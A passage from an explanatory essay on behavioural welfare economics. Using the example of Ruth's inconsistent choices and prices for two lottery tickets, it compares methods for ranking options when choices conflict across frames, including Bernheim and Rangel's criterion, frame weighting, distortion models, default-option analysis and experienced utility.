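If Ruth can have $6 instead of the dollar bet, she keeps the bet whether she is choosing or pricing. If she can have $12, she takes the cash in both tasks. Between $7 and $11, she takes the cash when choosing but keeps the bet when pricing. Her brother can conclude that the dollar bet is worth between $7 and $11 to her. By the same reasoning, the P-bet is worth between $7.50 and $8.

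The range for the P-bet lies entirely inside the range for the dollar bet, so the ranges can't settle which ticket is better. But the criterion can also compare the tickets directly, without using money values. Ruth could have had either ticket only when she chose directly between them, and she never took the dollar bet. The P-bet therefore ranks higher, and her brother should bring it. The cycle is also gone, because she now sometimes takes $9.50 over the dollar bet. The remaining ranking isn't transitive, because $9.50 ranks above the P-bet and the P-bet ranks above the dollar bet, but the criterion doesn't rank $9.50 against the dollar bet.

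Suppose the friend had added a rule to the pricing task that, with some probability, there will be no sale and Ruth will play whichever ticket she priced higher. This resembles the ordinal payment scheme that Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman used. If Ruth still names $8 and $11, she chooses the dollar bet through her prices even though the P-bet is available, so the two tickets are no longer ranked.

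The Pareto result explains the change. Under the original rule, the pricing frame covers only decisions between a ticket and cash, so the domain isn't rectangular. The added rule extends that frame to the pair of tickets. Ruth then ranks the tickets in opposite orders in the two frames, as two people might, so neither ticket dominates the other.

Her brother can produce the same difference without any new rule, by changing how he codes the prices.

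| What her prices count as | Value of the dollar bet | Value of the P-bet | Ranking of the tickets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statements, not choices | $7 | $7.50 | P-bet higher |
| Choices between each ticket and cash | $7 to $11 | $7.50 to $8 | P-bet higher |
| Choices between each ticket and cash, and between the tickets | $7 to $11 | $7.50 to $8 | None |

Ruth's answers are the same in every row. Reversals were also common under the ordinal scheme, so the payment rule may have little effect on what people say. If her brother counted a price as a choice between the tickets only when it determined which one she played, he would be letting a detail of the friend's procedure decide which ticket is better for her.

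Even the middle row depends on assuming that Ruth would decide the same way if she knew the offer. She names a price in one decision, before she knows the offer, and her brother splits that decision into separate choices between the ticket and each possible sum. Freeman and colleagues' results for choice lists show that the assumption can fail.

So the decision to code a valuation as a choice is itself normative, because it determines which options the valuation can count against and none of the theorems settles it. Someone who applies the criterion to prices or ratings needs to state and defend the coding, just as they would defend excluding an answer.

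### Bounds on what a change is worth

A range such as $7 to $11 can be enough to decide a practical question. For example, the court has to compensate Ruth for her destroyed dollar bet. In both tasks, she would choose an award above $11 over the ticket, and the ticket over an award below $7. Between those amounts, her answers conflict. Bernheim and Rangel define the two thresholds in general terms, as the payment above which the new situation is unambiguously better than the old one and the payment below which it is unambiguously worse.

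These payments don't always add up across several changes. Suppose the court replaces Ruth's dollar bet with a P-bet, which ranks higher as long as her prices count only as choices against cash. It then buys the P-bet from her for slightly more than $8. Each step compensates her fully, yet she ends up with about $8 for a ticket that would have cost the court $11 to replace directly with cash. Bernheim and Rangel aren't troubled by this, because an analyst compensating someone for a set of changes should consider them together. Their theorem guarantees only that the person doesn't finish with something that ranks below what they started with. That holds for Ruth, who takes $8 over the dollar bet in a direct choice. But a defendant would prefer to pay in two steps, so the court would need a rule for grouping the changes.

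Bernheim shows how to apply the bounds to a policy. Suppose people choose as if they were maximising *y* + *U*(*x*, *f*), where *y* is money, *x* is everything else they receive, and *f* is the frame. A policy moves someone from (*x*₀, *y*₀) to (*x*₁, *y*₁). Judged by the choices they make in frame *f*, the change is worth

*v*(*f*) = (*y*₁ − *y*₀) + *U*(*x*₁, *f*) − *U*(*x*₀, *f*).

Let *c*B be the lowest value of *v*(*f*) across the frames in the domain, and *c*A the highest. The policy benefits the person if it costs them less than *c*B and harms them if it costs more than *c*A. If the cost lies in the interval between them, the analyst has to report that the effect is ambiguous. Excluding a frame can narrow this interval but never widen it. When choices differ only slightly across frames, the interval is close to the single figure that standard analysis would give.

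If a policy changes only the frame, its bounds always lie on either side of zero (or at zero), so the analyst can't use the criterion to show that the new frame is better without a reason to exclude choices made in the old one.

*The Welfare Economics of Default Options in 401(k) Plans* (Bernheim, Fradkin and Popov, 2015) suggests that the interval can be narrow even when behaviour varies greatly between frames. American employers often enrol staff in a 401(k), a workplace pension savings plan, at a default contribution rate that employees can change. Raising the default, for example from 0% to 3% of pay, strongly affects how much people save. The paper considers several possible causes, including the cost of opting out, procrastination, inattention and anchoring on the default. Employees act as if changing their contribution were extremely costly. Under most of the psychological explanations,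 they would act as if it cost very little in some other frames, such as when they commit a day in advance to making the decision. An analyst who doesn't know which behaviour to respect might therefore expect very different conclusions about welfare.

The difference turned out to be small, because only people who opt out bear the cost. Suppose 20 out of 100 employees opt out and behave as if doing so costs them $50 on average. The other 80 stay with the default and behave as if opting out would cost them $2,000. The average apparent cost is $1,610 per employee. But since only the first 20 actually opt out, counting the costs in full gives a total of 20 × $50 = $1,000, or $10 per employee, while ignoring them gives zero.

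In Bernheim's summary of the results, the remaining ambiguity was surprisingly small, and useful conclusions could be drawn without deciding which frame reveals employees' true preferences. Those conclusions still relied on a model of behaviour, with assumptions about the form of people's utility and their choices in unobserved frames. Bernheim and colleagues report that both the best default and the degree of ambiguity depend on the behavioural model and the plan's other features. The study therefore shows that fairly precise policy advice is possible when frames conflict severely, but not that it is usually possible.

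### How much the criterion leaves unranked

Several theorists have objected that a criterion this cautious will rarely rank anything of interest. Bernheim concedes that it will leave many options unranked if inconsistencies are widespread. In that case, he argues, the ranking is missing because the analyst's knowledge is limited, and it is more honest to admit this than to hide it behind an assumption about true preferences. The analyst can always look for evidence that some of the choices were mistaken.

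*Predictive Power in Behavioral Welfare Economics* (Bouacida and Martin, 2017) examined how often the problem arises in two sets of real choices. One came from an experiment by Manzini and Mariotti, in which 102 students chose between plans for receiving €48 in instalments over nine months. The plans were divided into two groups of four, and the students chose from every possible subset of each group, as the theorem requires. The other set came from ten years of grocery purchases by 1,190 people living alone. Bouacida and Martin grouped each month's shopping into a bundle of six types of food, and assumed that a person could have bought any other bundle that was affordable at that month's prices.

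Ordinary revealed preference produced cycles for 53% of the students and all the shoppers. For those people, Bouacida and Martin calculated *P*\* and the transitive core, an alternative proposed by the economist Hiroki Nishimura. The transitive core keeps a comparison between two options only if it is consistent with how each of them compares with every other option.

| Measure | *P*\*: students | *P*\*: shoppers | Transitive core: students | Transitive core: shoppers |
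|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs of options ranked | 80% | 99.1% | 76% | 98.3% |
| Average number of options left as possibly best | 1.32 | 1.33 | 1.38 | 1.65 |
| People whose ranking still has a cycle | 0% | 21% | 0% | 0% |

The students' sets contained about two and a half plans on average, so narrowing them to 1.32 is a real gain, though far from a complete ranking. For roughly one student in eleven, the criterion ranked no more than half of the pairs. The precision of the guidance depended most on how many pairs a person had ranked both ways, by choosing *x* over *y* in one set and *y* over *x* in another. Among the students, the correlation between this number and precision was −0.98.

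The shoppers' 99.1% is less impressive than it looks, because the criterion treats a comparison as unambiguous until some choice contradicts it. A pair that few choices could have contradicted is therefore likely to count as ranked, and Bouacida and Martin acknowledge that missing choices can inflate the count. Missing choices also explain how 21% of the shoppers could have cycles that the theorem rules out. These shoppers are in the same position as Ruth before anyone asked her to choose from all three options. The transitive core had no cycles in these data, so it is a useful fallback for an analyst who can't observe every set, although its guarantee also depends on choices that the grocery data lack.

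Neither data set compares one elicitation mode with another, and preference reversals are a much harder test of the criterion. In Loomes and Pogrebna's second experiment, 118 of the 184 participants usually chose one bet but gave the other a higher median value. If those valuations counted as choices between the bets, the criterion would leave the pair unranked for at least 118 people. The criterion may rank most of what a person cares about and still fail to rank the pair that prompted the analysis.

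Noise makes this worse. If Ruth picks the P-bet seven times and the dollar bet once, the criterion no longer ranks the tickets, even if the eighth answer was a slip. Repeating a question is the best way to find out whether a conflict is real, but if every answer counts, repetition can only remove rankings. One remedy is to go by the answer she gives most often. Bernheim and Rangel are wary of following the majority of a person's choices, because an analyst can change the count by inventing variations on a frame. A rare frame may also be the one in which people decide best. These objections to counting across frames are much weaker when the count covers repeated answers to the same question. It therefore seems reasonable for Ruth's brother to settle on her usual answer within each task before he compares the tasks.

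He might also ask Ruth which of her answers he should follow. Bernheim and Rangel point out that this only adds one more choice situation. A larger domain can make *P*\* rank fewer pairs, but not more. To get a sharper ranking, he would have to treat her answer to this question as more authoritative than the answers it is about, and he would need a reason for that. If he asked her to confirm that it has this authority, he would need a reason to give that confirmation authority too. Her answer may still be evidence that she misunderstood something, which would be a reason to exclude one of the earlier answers.

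### Giving weights to the frames

Ruth's brother has to bring her something, even if the criterion doesn't rank the tickets. Naik and Reck (2024), in *Intrapersonal Utility Comparisons as Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, treat such a choice as a decision under uncertainty. They assume that there is a fact about what a person should choose, that the person's choices are consistent within each frame, and that the choices in one frame, the "normative frame", match what the person should choose. The planner doesn't know which frame that is.

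If one option is better in every frame, then it is better in the normative frame, wherever that is, so these assumptions justify ranking by Pareto dominance across frames. When the frames disagree, the planner has to trade them off. Naik and Reck adapt the standard theory of decisions under risk to show that, if the planner can attach a probability or weight *ψ*(*θ*) to each frame *θ* and meets the usual consistency conditions, an option's score is the weighted sum

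*w*(*x*) = Σ *ψ*(*θ*) · *u*(*x*, *θ*),

where *u*(*x*, *θ*) is the person's utility from *x* as judged in frame *θ*.

Ruth's brother could use her cash values as the utilities. The dollar bet is worth $7 in the choosing frame and $11 in the pricing frame, while the P-bet is worth $7.50 and $8. If he gives the pricing frame a weight of *q*, the dollar bet scores 7 + 4*q* and the P-bet scores 7.50 + 0.50*q*, so the dollar bet scores higher when *q* is above 1/7. He should therefore bring the dollar bet even if he is 80% sure that her choices are the better guide, because it would lose her only 50 cents if her choices are right and gain her $3 if her prices are right.

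He may be unable to settle on a value of *q*. For this case, Naik and Reck adapt a theory of ambiguity aversion, in which the planner scores each option by its lowest weighted sum across the weights that seem plausible. If any *q* from 0 to 1 is plausible, the dollar bet scores $7 and the P-bet $7.50, so he brings the P-bet. If he can narrow *q* to between 0.3 and 0.6, the worst case for both tickets is *q* = 0.3. The dollar bet then scores $8.20 and the P-bet $7.65, so he brings the dollar bet. The rule always produces an answer, but here the answer depends on which values of *q* he considers plausible.

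Even a planner with a single set of weights may want to avoid options whose value differs greatly across frames. Naik and Reck call this paternalistic risk aversion. In effect, it subtracts from each option's average score an amount that grows with the variance of its value across frames. With equal weights, the dollar bet averages $9 and the P-bet $7.75, but the dollar bet's values differ by $4 and the P-bet's by only 50 cents, so a sufficiently cautious brother would bring the P-bet.

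All these calculations assume that a dollar of value in one frame represents the same amount of welfare as a dollar in the other. Naik and Reck give conditions under which this holds. The person must be equally well off in every frame in some baseline situation, and extra money must raise their utility from that baseline by the same amount in every frame. The second condition is doubtful for Ruth if having to answer in dollars gave the prize extra weight. Her prices might then exaggerate the dollar bet's advantage, which they put at $3. If her brother ignored the amounts and counted only which ticket each frame favours, the tipping point for *q* would rise from 1/7 to 1/2. Naik and Reck don't claim to have solved this problem, which they compare to the old one of deciding whether a gain to one person outweighs a loss to another.

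In some problems, a planner can avoid relying on the weights. Naik and Reck revisit default options, where an extreme default can be attractive because it prompts people to decide actively. That is a good policy if their reluctance to opt out is a bias, but a bad one if opting out is a real burden. A safer policy is to set the default at the rate the person would choose if opting out were no burden. It does well under either view, because someone already at that rate has no reason to opt out. Ruth's brother has no such compromise, because he can bring only one of two tickets and each is the worse one in one of the frames.

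The approach also covers fewer cases than *P*\*. Naik and Reck require consistency within each frame, which excludes people whose direct choices are circular, like some of Li and Loomes's participants. They also exclude cases of limited attention, which can make unanimous choices misleading. The economists Masatlioglu, Nakajima and Ozbay described someone who notices only *x* when both *x* and *y* are available, and so always takes *x* despite preferring *y*. Bernheim and Rangel's criterion would rank *x* higher unless the analyst knew about the inattention and excluded those choices.

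A more basic objection is that a normative frame may not exist. If Bernheim is right to doubt that people have ready-made overall judgments, no frame reveals a preference that already existed. Naik and Reck allow the planner to treat the weights as philosophical judgments about how much each view of the person's welfare should count, instead of as probabilities. But then *q* isn't an estimate of anything, and Ruth's brother can't improve it by asking her more questions.

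## Recovering one preference by modelling the distortion

Many economists assume that Ruth did have a preference before anyone asked her. They think a single consistent ranking, her latent preference, lies behind all her answers, and that the process of answering distorts it. An analyst who can describe that process can work backwards from her answers to the ranking. Bernheim and Taubinsky (2018), in *Behavioral Public Economics*, call this approach behavioural revealed preference. The analyst models both a preference and the process that turns it into choices, fits both to the data, and uses only the preference to judge welfare.

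### Why a model might be necessary

Rubinstein and Salant argue in *Eliciting Welfare Preferences from Behavioural Data Sets* (2012) that nobody can draw useful conclusions about welfare from inconsistent behaviour without assuming something about how preferences lead to behaviour. In their first example, someone repeatedly chooses from the options *a*, *b* and *c*, which always appear in alphabetical order. On Mondays the person takes *c* if it is available and otherwise *a*. On Fridays they take *a* if it is available and otherwise *c*. Option *b* comes last on both days, but the order of *a* and *c* reverses.

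Now suppose the person is satisficing, which means they go through the list and take the first option that is good enough, or the best one if none is. Their standard may vary from day to day. On Mondays they pass over *a* to take *c*, so *a* can't have been good enough, and *c* must be better. On Fridays they may take *a* because their standard is lower and *a* comes first. The only ranking that fits both days is *c*, *a*, *b*.

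The data can also refute a model. In another version of satisficing, the person can't go back to an earlier option, so they end up with the last one if nothing is good enough. Taking *c* on Mondays would then mean that neither *a* nor *b* was good enough, and a person offered only those two would end up with *b*. In fact they take *a*, so this version is wrong.

Rubinstein and Salant describe each model by a distortion function *D*. For any true ranking, *D* gives all the rankings a person with that preference might display. A ranking could be the person's true one if the rankings *D* gives for it include every ranking the analyst has observed.

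In her direct choices, including those between each ticket and cash, Ruth ranked $9.50 first, the P-bet second and the dollar bet last. In her prices, she ranked the dollar bet first, $9.50 second and the P-bet last. One of Rubinstein and Salant's models assumes that people make only small errors, which can swap two neighbours in the true ranking but can't reverse two options that have another between them. So if a displayed ranking has something between two options, those two are in their true order. Her choices have the P-bet between $9.50 and the dollar bet, so she truly prefers $9.50 to the dollar bet. Her prices have $9.50 between the two tickets, so she truly prefers the dollar bet to the P-bet. Her brother should therefore bring the dollar bet.

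This conclusion depends on the amount of cash. If it were $6, the cash would come last in both of Ruth's rankings, with the two tickets next to each other, so the model wouldn't show which ticket was better.

A model can even overturn a comparison on which all the observed rankings agree. In another of Rubinstein and Salant's examples, someone ranks four options as *c*, *b*, *a*, *d* on one occasion and as *d*, *b*, *a*, *c* on another. Both rankings put *b* above *a*, so the unambiguous choice relation does too. The observer conjectures that a person who mistakenly reverses two options also reverses each of them with every option in between. Only two true rankings could then produce both answers, *c*, *a*, *b*, *d* and *d*, *a*, *b*, *c*, and both put *a* above *b*. If the first of these is the true ranking, the person swapped only *a* and *b* on the first occasion and reversed the whole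 ranking on the second.

In their 2014 article *Welfare economics and bounded rationality*, Manzini and Mariotti also argue for "model-based" over "model-less" welfare economics, though they discuss problems with models too. In *Which choices merit deference*, Ferreira uses their phrase "way to disrespect choice" for what the analyst needs. A model provides one by explaining how a choice could have gone wrong.

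But some models can explain so many patterns of choice that they reveal almost nothing about preferences. Freer and Nosratabadi (2024), in *On the Welfare (Ir)Relevance of Two-Stage Models*, studied models in which a person first shortlists some of the options and then picks the best of those. If the person picks *x*, it may have been the only option on the shortlist, so the choice needn't mean that *x* is better than anything else. In four prominent two-stage models, perfectly consistent choices reveal no preferences at all. In experimental data, ordinary revealed preference recovered 63% of the possible comparisons on average, while the best of the four models recovered 2%. Assuming that people always shortlist at least two options raised this to about 20%.

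### Correcting a price for a known bias

If a bias is well documented, an analyst may be able to correct a single answer for it. People tend to overweight small probabilities and underweight large ones, relative to expected utility. Bleichrodt, Pinto and Wakker proposed in 2001 that analysts correct for such biases when measuring a person's utility, then use the corrected utility in an ordinary expected-utility calculation.

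To correct Ruth's $11 price for the dollar bet, her brother needs a formula for the weight *w*(*p*) that people give to a probability *p*. Tversky and Kahneman published a widely used one in 1992:

*w*(*p*) = *p*^γ / [*p*^γ + (1 − *p*)^γ]^(1/γ), with γ = 0.61 for gains.

The weighting function gives a 30% chance a weight of 0.318. Suppose Ruth's utility for a sum *x* is *x*^α. If $11 is as good to her as the ticket, a 30% chance of $30, then 11^α = 0.318 · 30^α, so α is about 1.141. To find the corrected value *c*, her brother replaces the weight with the true probability and solves *c*^α = 0.3 · 30^α. This gives *c* = 30 · 0.3^(1/1.141), or about $10.44.

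The same steps raise the P-bet from $8 to $9.33, because the formula gives a 90% chance a weight of only 0.712. The correction narrows the gap between the tickets from $3 to $1.11, but the dollar bet stays ahead. The P-bet's price also implies an α of about 1.52, which is a problem for the model because Ruth is supposed to have only one utility function. Probability weighting of the usual size evidently doesn't explain why her prices disagree with her choice.

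Correcting for a different bias could reverse the order. In the earlier example of shifting weights, a dollar bet was worth $11.45 with the pricing weights but $7.07, less than the P-bet, with the choice weights. Her brother can't tell from the $11 alone which correction to make.

He also needs a reason to call the weighting an error. Bernheim and Taubinsky discuss the easier case of people who are wrong about the odds. The analyst estimates these people's mistaken beliefs, replaces them with the true probabilities, and can interpret the result as what they would choose if the odds were transparent, as when someone draws balls from an urn. Ruth already knows that the chance is 30%. If she still says $11 when looking at an urn with 30 winning balls out of 100, she has no false belief to correct. The correction then depends on the premise that a chance should count in proportion to its size,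 which Ruth may not accept.

### Learning from people whose choices don't change

With data on many people, an analyst can avoid specifying the distortion in full. Goldin and Reck (2018), in *Revealed Preference Analysis with Framing Effects*, start with people who would choose the same option in every frame. Their example is a company that wants to use its customers' data. Suppose 40% of customers agree when they have to opt in, and 65% let the company use their data when they have to opt out. Each customer faces only one of these defaults, so nobody can observe directly who would choose the same way under both. Goldin and Reck make four assumptions:

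- The default doesn't affect whether a customer would prefer to share their data.
- Which default a customer faces is unrelated to what they would choose under either one, as it would be if the company assigned defaults at random.
- Customers who would make the same choice under both defaults prefer what they choose.
- The default pulls everyone it affects in the same direction, so nobody shares their data only when sharing is not the default.

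The 40% who opt in are choosing against the default. By the last assumption, they would also share their data if sharing were the default, so they are consistent. The 35% who opt out are consistent for the same reason, and the remaining 25% follow the default. Of the consistent customers, 40/(40 + 35), or 53%, prefer to share. In general, if a share *Y*₀ picks an option when it isn't the default and *Y*₁ when it is, the share of consistent people who prefer it is

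*Y*₀ / (*Y*₀ + 1 − *Y*₁).

The method doesn't show what the other 25% want, so the proportion of all customers who prefer to share could be from 40% (if none of them do) to 65% (if all of them do).

Goldin and Reck applied the method to an American company that changed its pension plan from opt-in to opt-out. Enrolment was 49.1% among employees hired before the change and 85.9% among those hired after it. By the formula, 63.2% of employees were consistent, and 77.7% of those preferred to enrol. Estimating the preferences of all employees requires a further assumption about those who follow the default.

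| Assumption about employees who follow the default | Share of them who prefer to enrol | Share of all employees who prefer to enrol |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0–100% | 49.1–85.9% |
| They have the same preferences as consistent employees | 77.7% | 77.7% |
| They have the same preferences as consistent employees of the same pay, age, sex and race | 70.9% | 75.0% |
| They follow it because too little is at stake for them to make an active choice | 56.1% | 69.2% |

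The assumption in the second row is doubtful, because enrolment was more popular among consistent employees in groups where more people were consistent. But under any of the last three assumptions, most employees prefer to enrol, so an employer could conclude this without deciding which assumption is right.

Another way to learn about people who follow the default is to find something that makes them less likely to follow it but doesn't change what they want, such as more time to decide. Suppose simpler privacy controls raise the proportion of consistent customers from 75% to 95%. If the proportion who share their data when they have to opt in rises from 40% to 45%, the newly consistent customers are made up of 5% of all customers who prefer to share and 15% who don't. A quarter of this group wants to share, compared with 53% of the customers who were consistent before.

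The method can't detect a bias that affects people in every frame. Some employees may decline to enrol under both defaults because they give too much weight to spending now, and Goldin and Reck's third assumption would count this as their preference. Without the fourth assumption, the data would show only that at least 35% of all employees prefer to enrol. In principle, a majority could then choose one option under each default while most people preferred the other.

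We can apply the method to preference reversals by treating choosing and pricing as the two frames. In Loomes and Pogrebna's second experiment, people chose the P-bet 80% of the time, but only 14% valued it above the dollar bet. If choosing favours the P-bet and pricing favours the dollar bet, then about 14% of people preferred the P-bet in both tasks and 20% preferred the dollar bet in both, so roughly 41% of the consistent people preferred the P-bet. The share among all participants could be anything from 14% to 80%, because two thirds of them were inconsistent. Ruth would be one of the inconsistent people, so at best her brother could guess her preference from consistent people who resemble her.

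### The ranking that contradicts the fewest answers

Apesteguia and Ballester (2015), in *A Measure of Rationality and Welfare*, propose a method that works for one person and doesn't require the analyst to specify a bias. It looks for the ranking that comes closest to the person's choices. Suppose someone picks *a* from a set *A*. For any ranking *P*, count the options in *A* that *P* places above *a*. These are the better options the person passed over if *P* is right, and each would have to swap places with *a* to make the choice fit the ranking. If *f*(*A*, *a*) is the share of the data in which the person picks *a* from *A*, the total for *P* is

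Σ *f*(*A*, *a*) · (number of options in *A* that *P* ranks above *a*).

The best ranking is the one that requires the fewest swaps in total. This minimum, called the swaps index, measures how inconsistent the person is. Picking the worst of ten options adds nine swaps, while picking the second best adds one.

The swaps method uses all the data to rank each pair of options, so it can also contradict the unambiguous choice relation. Suppose a person chooses *x* over *y* in 45% of the data, *y* over *z* in another 45%, *y* from all three in 5%, and *z* over *x* in the last 5%. The person never chooses *x* when *z* is available, so the unambiguous choice relation puts *z* above *x*. The swaps method gives the ranking *x*, *y*, *z*, which needs swaps in only 10% of the data, while every other ranking needs them in at least 45%.

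Ruth originally chose the P-bet over the dollar bet, and her prices imply that she would also choose the dollar bet over $9.50 and $9.50 over the P-bet. Suppose her friend asks ten questions about these three pairs, and Ruth always gives the same answer for the same pair. Each question offers only two options, so a ranking's total is the number of answers it contradicts, divided by ten. In the table, the first set of questions produces 5 answers for the P-bet over the dollar bet, 3 for the dollar bet over $9.50, and 2 for $9.50 over the P-bet. The second set produces 2, 3 and 5.

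| Ranking, best first | Answers contradicted, first set | Answers contradicted, second set |
|---|---|---|
| P-bet, dollar bet, $9.50 | 2 | 5 |
| P-bet, $9.50, dollar bet | 5 | 8 |
| Dollar bet, P-bet, $9.50 | 7 | 7 |
| Dollar bet, $9.50, P-bet | 5 | 2 |
| $9.50, P-bet, dollar bet | 3 | 3 |
| $9.50, dollar bet, P-bet | 8 | 5 |

The first set favours the P-bet and the second favours the dollar bet, even though Ruth hasn't changed her mind. Her friend has only changed how often he asks each question. The index is 0.2 for both sets, so it doesn't reflect this difference. If her friend asked about each pair equally often, three rankings would tie, two with the P-bet above the dollar bet and one with it below.

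The method treats a rare answer as a slip, which is reasonable when the frequencies depend on the person. But someone else usually decides how often Ruth faces each question. *The Swaps Index for Consumer Choice* (Lu and Netzer, 2023) describes this frequency as external to the decision-maker and gives the example of an experimenter who sets it.

Apesteguia and Ballester proved that their method recovers the true preference if the person picks the truly better of any two options at least as often as the worse one, on average across the sets that contain both. This condition holds if people usually choose the best option but occasionally pick one at random. Lu and Netzer extended the result to consumer choice under a similar condition, and found that some models violate it, including a model of limited attention.

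Ruth's ten answers can't satisfy the condition. They form a cycle, so every ranking contradicts an answer she gives every time. The method still produces a ranking for her, but the theorem gives her brother no reason to think it is her true preference. The method is better suited to occasional mistakes than to a persistent conflict between two ways of eliciting preferences.

### One model with several readings

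Bernheim thinks modelling the distortion is sometimes justified but usually requires more knowledge of how people choose than economists have. Even a model that describes behaviour perfectly may not reveal what is good for the person. Suppose everyone agrees that people discard any option whose score *u* is below some threshold, then take the remaining option with the highest score *s*. One economist says *u* is utility and *s* is salience, or how much an option stands out, so people take the most noticeable option that is good enough. Another says *u* is salience and *s* is utility, so people take the best option they notice. A third says both scores are preferences, which people struggle to reconcile.

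Let the threshold be 5, and suppose a diner can have a burger with *s* = 9 and *u* = 6 or a salad with *s* = 5 and *u* = 8. All three economists correctly predict that the diner will take the burger. The first thinks the salad would have been better, the second thinks the burger was better, and the third sees a conflict. Observing more choices of the same kind won't show which economist is right, because all three make the same predictions about them.

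If people's reports of their own well-being rose with *u* but not with *s*, the first economist would have a good case. Bernheim expects that the reports would more often rise with both, since attractive options tend to stand out. He sees the same ambiguity in the standard model of impatience, in which people give extra weight to the present. Economists usually treat the extra weight as a bias, but someone could hold that happiness comes from living in the moment and that people overthink the future.

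### Many models for the same answers

Bernheim's other main objection is that different models often fit the same choices. (Computer scientists have proved a parallel result about inferring rewards from behaviour.) Ruth's answers are an example. The model of small errors fitted both of her rankings and implied that she prefers the dollar bet. Rubinstein and Salant also describe a model in which something in the situation highlights certain options and moves them up the ranking. If pricing in dollars highlights the dollar bet because of its large prize, and nothing is highlighted when Ruth chooses, then her choices show her true ranking and her prices are distorted. This model fits her answers equally well, but it implies that she prefers the P-bet.

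New data could in principle eliminate one of the models. Ruth's brother could ask her what chance of winning $40 would be as good to her as each ticket and as the $9.50. If her answers put the P-bet first, $9.50 second and the dollar bet last, the model of small errors would fail, because her prices put them in the reverse order and the two orders can't both be true.

Her brother could keep the highlighting model by adding that answering in probabilities highlights the P-bet. Butler and Loomes's finding that such valuations favour the P-bet gives him some reason to add this. But if he can always name another highlighted option after seeing the answers, no answer will count against the model. Bernheim complains that behavioural economists often revise theories in this way when they fail a test, instead of abandoning them.

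He also thinks that a claim about someone's true preference should imply that they would act on it in some setting without the distortion. If a man wouldn't order salad under any circumstances, an economist has no basis for saying that he really prefers salad but always gives in to habit. By this standard, the analyst needs more evidence in the four-option example, where the model ranked *a* above *b* although both answers ranked *b* above *a*. The analyst should look for conditions in which the conjectured mistakes don't occur and see whether the person then puts *a* first.

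### The assumptions behind doing without a model

Defenders of models can reply that Bernheim and Rangel's criterion also rests on assumptions about what counts as a frame and which choices to exclude. Whether it ranked Ruth's tickets depended on how her brother coded her prices. To choose a coding, he needed some view of what she was doing when she named a price, and that view is already part of a model. Excluding the wrong choices could also produce a definite but wrong ranking.

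Bernheim accepts that every approach needs assumptions, and his own framework lets analysts exclude a choice on the basis of a model. But an analyst who insists on a single true preference has to keep attributing choices to bias until the rest are consistent, even without a good reason. Bernheim and Taubinsky mention studies in which the weather at the moment of decision affected choices that had no immediate consequences. They know of no objective grounds for saying that rain biases people and sunshine doesn't, or the reverse, yet an analyst who assumes one true preference has to treat at least one of the conflicting choices as biased. Under Bernheim and Rangel's criterion, the analyst can keep both choices and leave the options unranked.

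Rubinstein and Salant's approach can be cautious too. When several models fit, they keep every ranking that is consistent with at least one of them. Ruth's brother could act on whatever those rankings have in common without knowing which model is right. All of them place $9.50 above either ticket, but they differ on which ticket is better. He still needs evidence about how Ruth arrives at her prices before he can use a model to decide which ticket to bring.

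## Judging by experience or by informed preference

Every method so far has relied on Ruth's answers, even if it corrected or discarded some. Two other standards could overrule all her answers. The first is which ticket would give her the better experience, and the second is which ticket she would want if she knew all the relevant facts and reasoned well.

### Utility as experience

The utilitarian philosopher Jeremy Bentham used "utility" to mean pleasure and pain. Modern economists use the word for the weight an outcome carries in someone's decisions, which they infer from choices. *Back to Bentham?* (Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin, 1997) calls Bentham's concept experienced utility and the modern one decision utility. In the paper's example, a man with severe amnesia owns two toasters, one of which gives him a painful shock. By the next morning he has forgotten the shock and doesn't care which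 toaster he uses, so the two have the same decision utility for him but very different experienced utilities.

The basic unit of their theory is instant utility, how good or bad a moment feels, with zero for a neutral moment. People can report it as an experience unfolds, for example by moving a slider. To get the total utility of a whole episode, the analyst needs a rule for combining its moments. Kahneman and colleagues propose three conditions:

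- Adding a neutral period to an episode leaves its total utility unchanged.
- Raising instant utility at any moment never lowers the total.
- Replacing one part of an episode with a part that has a higher total utility raises the total for the whole episode.

Given some technical assumptions, they prove that these conditions hold if and only if total utility ranks episodes by

∫ *v*(*u*(*t*)) d*t*,

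where *u*(*t*) is instant utility at time *t*, and *v* is a function that never decreases and equals zero at zero. A further condition makes *v* unnecessary: adding the same amount of instant utility to two episodes, for the same length of time, never changes their order. The ranking then depends only on the area under the curve of instant utility, so an hour of steady pain is twice as bad as half an hour.

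The third condition applies to feelings, not activities. A long walk is more pleasant after a morning at a desk than after a morning of tennis, so the condition would seem wrong if the theory added up activities. Because the theory adds up feelings, a walk that tennis has made tiring is counted with a lower instant utility. The rule also ignores order and timing, so anyone who thinks a life that improves is better than one that declines, even if both contain the same moments, will reject it.

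### What people remember and expect

People's memories don't follow this rule. In a Toronto hospital, patients rated their discomfort every minute during a colonoscopy and later rated the total pain. Their later ratings correlated at 0.67 with the average of the worst and final moments, but at only 0.03 with the length of the procedure, which varied widely.

In another experiment, 32 people held one hand in water at 14°C for 60 seconds. In a separate trial, they did the same with the other hand, then kept it in for 30 more seconds while the water warmed to 15°C. The longer trial only added discomfort, yet 69% chose to repeat it. Among the 21 people whose pain clearly fell during the extra time, 17 chose it. Their pain averaged 8.5 at 60 seconds and 4.4 at 90 seconds, on a scale from 0 to 14. If it fell steadily, the extra 30 seconds added about 190 units to their total pain (30 seconds at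 an average of 6.45). But if the pain peaked at 60 seconds, the extra time lowered the average of peak and final pain from 8.5 to 6.45, which would make the memory less unpleasant.

The form of the question matters here too. When people saw descriptions of a long and a short trial side by side, they almost always chose the short one. When they rated such descriptions one at a time, most judged them by the peak and the end and ignored the duration. But asking people to choose rather than rate does not by itself prevent mistakes. The people in the cold-water experiment were also choosing, and they went wrong because they compared two memories without seeing that one trial contained the other.

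Predictions are also unreliable. In two experiments, people couldn't predict how their liking for ice cream, yogurt or music would change over a week. Kahneman and Sugden (2005) argue that people mispredict their experience because they underestimate how far they will adapt to new circumstances and exaggerate the importance of whatever they are thinking about. They suggest that policy analysts might avoid some anomalies of preference by measuring experience directly.

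Kahneman and colleagues apply their theory only where someone has already judged that experience is a relevant standard, and they don't claim that experience is all that matters. They also don't conclude that officials should override people's choices, since freedom has value and officials may abuse their power.

### Ruth's tickets before and after the draw

This standard is attractive for Ruth's brother because he could use her experience to decide between her conflicting answers. If he hands her a ticket, how it feels to hold it and to win or lose shouldn't depend on whether her friend once asked her to choose or to name a price.

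But a gamble doesn't produce a single experience. Ruth waits for the draw, then wins or loses, and how she feels over time depends on the result. Suppose her brother could measure all of this as instant utility multiplied by minutes. Waiting with the P-bet is pleasant because she expects to win, but losing it is a bitter surprise. With the dollar bet, the wait is more anxious and losing is a mild disappointment.

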